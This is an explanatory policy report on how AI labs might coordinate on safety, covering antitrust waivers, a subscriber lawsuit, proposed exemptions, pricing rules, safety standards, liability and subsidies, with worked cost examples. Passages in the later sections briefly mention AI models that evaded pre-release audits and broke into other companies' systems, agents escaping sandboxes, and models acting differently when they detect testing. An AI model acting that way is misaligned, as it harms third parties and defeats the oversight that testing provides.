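In his September 12 essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). He went well beyond conversations by suggesting, according to Holland & Knight, that labs in democratic countries could agree to limit the computing used for training and the use of AI to improve AI.

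Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that labs needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the talks needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. OpenAI and Amodei may both be right, because the talks seem to be about safety cooperation, while the harder legal questions concern a joint slowdown.

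Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down, largely through their public replies to Amodei, and that this makes AI subscriptions worth less. The subscribers don't object to any lab slowing down on its own. They will have trouble proving an agreement, because publicly supporting a proposal isn't a promise to follow it. Also, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models later that month, and OpenAI's pause followed a security failure of its own. Even a weak lawsuit costs money and can expose internal messages, which gives some support to the worry that labs will avoid useful talks unless they have protection.

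American officials were mostly sceptical of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large labs might use both to keep out competitors. Suppose the big labs agreed on tests that cost each lab $100 million a year, and a law then made them compulsory. A lab that sells a billion units would pay $0.10 a unit, but one that sells ten million would pay $10, which is more than the price of a unit in the earlier examples. Ferguson's objection is weaker for sharing attack data, as long as small labs can take part.

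Some critics of big technology companies went further. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said labs need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Accounts also differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

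Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division in September, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". His department was also reportedly considering new guidance. The division's approach could change because President Trump has nominated Adam Candeub to lead it, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

The most concrete proposal in Congress comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Asianet Newsable reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. As described, it wouldn't protect a joint delay or an agreement on prices.

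*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members were also pressing that month for the bill to include stricter controls on chip exports. The bill lapses if it hasn't passed by January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

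### What could replace the guidelines of 2000?

From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under these guidelines, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to an agreement that was reasonably necessary to a useful joint project, even if agreements of that type are usually illegal per se. The guidelines also included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would normally not challenge.

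The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Ferguson, then a commissioner but not yet chair, voted against the withdrawal. The law didn't change, but labs lost the clearest account of how the agencies would apply it.

Restoring the old antitrust safety zones would do little for the biggest labs. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of up to 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. If six labs had market shares of 35%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%, each of the two largest would exceed the 20% limit even without a partner.

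| Labs that cooperate | Combined share | Within the 20% zone? | Other labs left | Within the research zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three smallest | 20% | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| The two largest | 65% | No | 4 | Yes |
| The four largest | 90% | No | 2 | No |
| All six | 100% | No | 0 | No |

An agreement among only the three smallest labs would do little to slow a race, while one among all six would fall outside both zones. The EU similarly limits its automatic exemption for joint research between competitors to those with a combined market share of 25% or less. A safe harbour for AI safety would make more sense if it depended on what labs share or test rather than on their size. For example, a rule could protect any exchange of technical data about attacks, regardless of who takes part, but no exchange of prices or release dates.

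The main options differ in what they would cover and in whether they would stop private lawsuits.

| Option | What it would cover | Would it stop private lawsuits? | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines or a policy statement | Whatever the agencies choose to describe | No, but courts may find it persuasive | Under consideration in September |
| Business review letter | One proposed agreement | No | Available |
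| Notification under the 1993 research act | Joint research and testing | No, but it limits damages | Available |
| Amending that act to allow safety pauses | Temporary pauses, subject to review | No, but courts would use the rule of reason | Felstead's proposal |
| Banks-Schiff exemption | Sharing information about certain threats | Yes, within its terms | Defence bill still pending in November |

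In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The process can be slow, but in 2020 the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about urgent pandemic projects within seven days. They could make the same promise for AI safety projects. These letters don't stop customers or state governments from suing.

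Felstead's amendment to the 1993 act would go further than the other options, because it would allow a joint pause in response to a specific danger. The pause would have to be open to scrutiny, limited in time and clearly linked to reducing the risk. He also favours a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt information and assistance shared to reduce risks from frontier models. The bill's wording fits a warning or a joint investigation much better than a promise to stop training.

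Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might allow labs to slow AI development jointly without new legislation. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Before such an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive one couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The agreement must serve national defence, and it's unclear whether slowing AI development would count.

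Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many said guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. This seems right for threat data and testing, where labs could ask for a business review letter now. It's much less convincing for a joint delay, because an agency can promise not to sue the labs but can't promise that their subscribers won't.

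## Which rules could keep prices low and safety funded?

An antitrust exemption would let labs cooperate on safety, but it wouldn't oblige any of them to spend money on it. Governments could instead change the rules on prices or require the safety work directly. A good rule would ensure that money reaches safety work and that a careless lab can't undercut a careful one. It would also let prices stay low and new labs enter the market, and regulators would be able to enforce it.

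Nobody has tested these rules on AI labs, so any comparison has to rely on economic models, similar rules elsewhere and worked examples. Consider the two hypothetical labs from earlier, which each sell a billion units a year. The careful lab's full cost is $4.80 a unit, including $0.80 for safety. Its rival has a full cost of $4.10, including $0.10 for safety, and charges $4.20. If the careful lab cuts its safety work until it can match that price, the two labs' combined safety spending falls from $0.9 billion a year to $0.3 billion.

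### Rules that act on price

A price floor of $4.80 would let the careful lab cover its costs, but it would also give the rival a margin of $0.70 a unit without requiring it to spend any of that on safety. Customers also wouldn't benefit when AI became cheaper to run. If better chips halved the cost of inference to $1.00 a unit, the price would stay at $4.80 until a regulator lowered the floor, and each lab would collect an extra $1 billion a year.

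Another option is to change how courts count safety costs in predatory-pricing cases. Courts now count only what a lab actually spends, but they could add the cost of adequate safety work to the rival's costs even if the rival doesn't do the work. Under a test based on full cost, the safe harbour would then start at $4.80 instead of $4.10.

But the court would first have to decide how much safety work is adequate, and so set a safety standard in a pricing case. In the US and the EU, the test would still apply only to powerful firms, and the rival could comply by raising its price to $4.80 without spending the extra money on safety.

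Edlin's proposed freeze on a dominant firm's price cuts would mainly help newcomers with low costs. It applies when a newcomer offers a substantial discount, such as 20%. If the dominant lab charged $5.00, a newcomer would have to charge $4.00 to trigger the freeze, which is below the full cost of both labs in the example. A newcomer with the careful lab's costs could trigger it without a loss only if the dominant lab charged at least $6.00. The freeze could therefore do most for newcomers that spend less on safety.

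### China's ban on selling below cost

China comes closest to testing pricing rules in an AI market. Its government is campaigning against "involution", its term for price wars that exhaust an industry without improving its products. *依法依规治理低价无序竞争* (金, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that persistent below-cost selling leaves companies that invest in technology and quality unable to afford improvements. A careful AI lab could make a similar complaint about paying for safety. 金 accepts price cuts that come from better technology or efficiency, and wants regulators to check sellers' costs to distinguish such cuts from dumping.

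China's current price law bans below-cost sales of goods. China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* explains that a draft amendment would extend the ban to services and stop online platforms from forcing other businesses to sell below cost. Like California's statute, the draft covers sales meant to drive out competitors, with exceptions for reasons such as clearing perishable or surplus stock. Officials published the draft in July 2025, partly to curb price wars, according to Changhao (2025), in *Translation*. China's cabinet had approved it in principle by November 2026, but the legislature still has to pass it.

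Chinese legislators also revised the anti-unfair competition law in June 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Lawmakers adopt revised law on fair market practices* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* notes that the revision took effect that October and created new offences for platforms, including one on below-cost pricing.

Access to an AI model is a service, so the current price law probably doesn't cover it, but the amended one would. Regulators have also put informal pressure on AI companies. vc.ru's *Власти Китая потребовали от местных ИИ-компаний и маркетплейсов пересмотреть «убыточную» ценовую политику*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in February 2026 China's market regulator told technology platforms and AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, to stop competing through loss-making prices.

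AI prices kept falling. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its flagship model permanent, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek slashes price of flagship model*. A month later, *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were still offering discounts to win market share. Analysts expected more cuts because the models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. Some of these prices may be above cost, and even the amended law would allow those.

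The car industry shows how hard a ban on below-cost sales is to enforce. Trivium China's *Beijing's Involution Toolkit* reports that Chinese carmakers have evaded the existing ban by leaving discounts out of their revenue figures, or shipping and warranties out of their costs. New accounting standards set a common way to calculate what a car costs to make. Trivium China concludes that the campaign as a whole hasn't worked so far, but the Economic Daily commentary claims that profits have partly recovered in some industries.

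Regulators want industry associations to write more cost standards like the one for cars, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition*. A standard for AI would have to specify how many units to spread a model's training cost over. Otherwise, a lab could make a low price look profitable by assuming the model would sell for three years when its successor was due in six months.

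Even perfect enforcement wouldn't help the careful lab in the example. Its rival charges $4.20 and has a full cost of $4.10, so it isn't selling below cost.

### Making safety a common cost

Suppose the law instead requires every lab to do the careful lab's safety work. The rival's full cost rises by $0.70, to $4.80, so its cost advantage disappears. Labs still compete on price, but they now have to do so by finding cheaper chips, training more efficiently or meeting the standard at lower cost.

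If both labs charge $4.80, customers pay $1.2 billion a year more than at $4.20, the same increase as under the price floor. But the two labs together spend $1.6 billion a year on safety. Under the floor, they would spend $0.9 billion if the careful lab kept up its safety work, and $0.2 billion if it cut back to its rival's level.

A standard keeps prices lower if it specifies a result instead of a budget. If the law requires monitors to catch a certain share of dangerous requests, a lab that cuts the cost of doing this from $0.20 to $0.05 a unit can lower its price by $0.15. Under a required budget, the lab would have to keep spending the $0.20. But results are hard to measure for rare disasters, so a standard for those would have to specify precautions, such as testing whether an agent can escape its sandbox.

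Brookings argues for enforceable standards that apply to every company, because a voluntary code is only as effective as its least compliant member. It suggests that companies and civil society write the standards under government supervision, and that the market should reward companies that exceed them. One precedent it cites is the US financial industry's own code, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.

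It also cites the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers as a precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the code's ban on discussing fees, but the code still requires engineers to put public safety first. An industry can therefore enforce a duty of safety without controlling prices.

Some laws already require labs to do safety work. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

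California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large labs to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But each lab writes its own plan, so two labs can comply while spending very different amounts on safety.

The penalties may also be too small. The rival would save $700 million a year by ignoring a standard. At a price of $4.20, its revenue is $4.2 billion, so the largest EU fine would be $126 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

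The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is a stronger threat. If the rival made a quarter of its sales in the EU, it would lose $550 million a year in revenue, after subtracting inference costs. That loss and the fine together would nearly equal what the rival saves, but only if the Commission is certain to catch it.

Regulators could improve the odds with outside audits. A regulator could assign auditors to labs and pay them from a fund that all labs contribute to, so that auditors don't compete for business by being lenient, as the emissions-testing stations did.

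### Can a weak standard make AI less safe?

A safety rule can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a lab that builds a general AI model and a developer that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They first agree on how to share the revenue. The lab then does some safety work, and the developer can add more.

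In the simplest version, revenue equals the final product's level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, if the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now suppose a regulator requires the developer, but not the lab, to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.38. The product already exceeds that level without the rule, but under the rule the lab can do no safety work and leave the developer to reach 0.38 alone. The lab's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.19, but its cost falls from 0.0625 to zero, so its profit rises slightly. The developer accepts this because it still makes a small profit.

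| Minimum safety level | Lab's contribution | Product's safety | Lab's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Developer 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Lab 0.50, developer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the two companies split revenue equally, any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the developer alone makes the product less safe. A stricter minimum makes it safer but leaves the developer with nearly all the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires for any split in which both companies get something. The range of harmful rules is wider when the lab gets more of the revenue.

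Rules for both companies can make both better off, as in the last row. An informal promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the lab had raised safety to 0.50, the developer would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going to 1.00. The lab would expect this and do less itself. A legal minimum stops the developer from breaking its promise, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

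Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels do not backfire in this way. In his model, a minimum for customer firms' products changes nothing if the firms already exceed it. A minimum above their current level makes the products safer, and the provider never responds by investing less. He attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition or bargaining directly. However, the companies in their model do bargain over revenue, and the timing of that bargain probably matters more than the differences he cites.

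In Laufer and colleagues' model, the lab and the developer fix their revenue shares before either invests. If the lab then does less safety work, the developer can't demand better terms to make up for doing more. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. A firm that has to meet a safety standard will pay more for a model that already meets most of it, so the provider loses income if it neglects safety.

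The AI market has both kinds of deal. A developer that buys tokens at the current price can see at least some of an AI model's faults before paying, as in Tsoy's model. A cloud company that agrees to a share of revenue from AI models that don't exist yet is closer to the developer in Laufer and colleagues' model. A regulator can't easily tell which kind of deal will dominate, so it's safer to put duties on the labs as well as on their customers. The EU and California laws place duties directly on labs.

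A safety standard that applies only to the provider can have less effect than expected, because customer firms may respond by doing less themselves. Suppose each firm in Tsoy's model wants the equivalent of 100 of its own data points for safety training. The provider supplies 2,500 less relevant data points, which are worth as much as 50 of the firm's own, and the firm adds the other 50. If a law makes the provider supply 6,400, these are worth 80, so the firm adds only 20 and its product is no safer. The product becomes safer only if the provider has to supply more than 10,000. The law could still save the industry money, since one provider's work replaces work at many firms.

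This applies only to problems customers can fix themselves, and Tsoy assumes regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Neither model includes a careful lab and a careless one competing for the same customers, so neither tests the main advantage of a common standard.

### Liability and subsidies

Liability makes a lab pay for harm after it happens, so a regulator doesn't have to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile. If each of the rival's units does $1.00 of harm to outsiders and each of the careful lab's does $0.10, as assumed earlier, paying for all of that harm would raise the rival's cost to $5.10 a unit and the careful lab's to $4.90. The rival would then save money by copying the careful lab's safety work.

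Courts rarely make companies pay for all the harm they cause. If victims recovered only half, the careful lab's cost would be $4.85 and the rival's $4.60, so the rival would still save money by neglecting safety. The careful lab would be cheaper only if labs had to pay for at least 78% of the harm. Victims would also need proof, and no lab could pay for a large enough disaster. In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents increase safety investment but lower profits, which could slow the adoption of AI.

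Subsidies avoid the price increase. If the government paid labs $0.70 a unit for doing the full safety work, the careful lab could charge $4.20 and still make $0.10 a unit. The rival could do the same work at no extra cost. Taxpayers would pay $1.4 billion a year if both labs took part.

The government could recover that money with a tax of $0.70 a unit. A lab that did the safety work would break even on the scheme, and one that didn't would pay the tax and get nothing back. Prices would then rise to about $4.80, as they would under a standard. Either way, labs would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety work.

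Who should get a safety subsidy depends on who does the safety training. In Tsoy's model, if customer firms already do some of it, subsidising them makes their products safer, while a small subsidy to the provider would mostly replace the firms' own training. If the provider does all the training, only a subsidy to the provider makes a difference. For AI, this favours spending public money on work that only labs can do, such as research into whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

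The table applies each rule to the two labs. It assumes that sales don't change and that competition pushes prices down towards cost.

| Rule | Price per unit | Yearly safety spending by both labs | Can a lab gain by neglecting safety? | Hardest part to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $4.20 | $0.3 billion | Yes | None |
| Ban on below-cost sales | $4.20 | $0.3 billion | Yes | Working out a lab's true costs |
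| Price floor | $4.80 | $0.2–0.9 billion | Yes, through a higher margin | Finding hidden discounts |
| Safety standard | $4.80 | $1.6 billion | Only by breaking the law | Checking that the work is real |
| Full liability | $4.90 | $1.6 billion | Only if it escapes paying | Proving which lab caused the harm |
| Subsidy of $0.70 a unit | $4.20, plus $1.4 billion in public money | Up to $1.6 billion | No | Telling safety work from product work |

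### The case against safety standards

A safety standard does best in this example partly because both labs are large. The careful lab's fixed safety work costs it $0.60 a unit, but the same work would cost $12 a unit for a newcomer that sells only 50 million units a year. A standard that required everything a big lab does for safety would be the kind of moat that Ferguson, the FTC chair, warned about.

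California's law reduces the burden on small companies by reserving its strictest duties for labs with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a small lab can build a dangerous model, and Jagadeesan and colleagues' analysis suggests that newcomers may enter the market partly because less scrutiny lets them be less safe. It may be better to require monitoring and testing for any model with dangerous abilities, and broader research only from large labs. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, they would add $0.40 a unit to the newcomer's costs instead of $12.

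A standard can also target the wrong risks. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly its models would later behave. A law written in early 2026 would probably have required similar tests, and labs' models could have passed them and still broken into other companies' systems. Regulators would have to update the tests after each serious incident. That is easier if the law sets general duties and leaves the details to an agency, but labs would then find it harder to predict their costs.

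Companies may also treat a minimum as a target. Suppose a careful lab spends $0.6 billion a year on fixed safety work and its rival spends $0.1 billion, for a total of $0.7 billion. A new standard then requires each lab to run tests that cost $0.3 billion a year. If customers take a pass as proof that a model is safe enough, the careful lab gets little credit for doing more and may cut back to the minimum. Each lab would then spend $0.3 billion, and the total would fall to $0.6 billion. The cuts would probably come from long-term research that no test measures. Publishing detailed audit results instead of a pass or fail would give the careful lab some reason to keep doing more.

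Open models limit what these rules can achieve. A government can require a foreign lab to meet its standard before selling in its market, but it can't make someone run a monitor on a model they have already downloaded. If the standard added $0.70 a unit to the price of a closed model, some customers would move to unmonitored open models. How many would leave depends on how much better the closed models are. A standard for closed models should therefore be cheap to meet where the risk is small, and regulators would have to deal with the most dangerous open models before they are released.

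### Would fewer, richer labs be safer?

In most of the race models, labs take less care when more of them compete. A government could respond by allowing labs to merge or letting a price war drive some out of business. Either might slow the race in a way that a safety standard can't, because a standard doesn't reduce the reward for being first.

Suppose the two labs merge and still sell two billion units a year. The merged lab trains only one model, so its full cost is $3.50 a unit, including the careful lab's monitoring and fixed safety work. Without a rival, it raises the price to $6.00, and customers pay $3.6 billion a year more than they would at $4.20.

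If the merged lab also chose to double its fixed safety work, it would spend $1.6 billion a year on safety, the same as the two labs under a standard. But the extra amount customers pay would be three times as large as under the standard, and the lab could cut the work at any time. The merged lab's safety researchers would share all their results, and it could delay a release without losing customers to the other lab. These advantages would matter much less if foreign labs or open models were close behind.

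Merging two labs would also take away the choice of supplier that now lets business customers leave after a safety failure, and it would give one company control of a technology that many others depend on. A government could require the merged lab to spend more on safety, but it would need the same auditors and penalties as it would for two labs. A failed merger policy would also be much harder to reverse than a bad safety standard, because a regulator can't easily bring back a lab that has closed.
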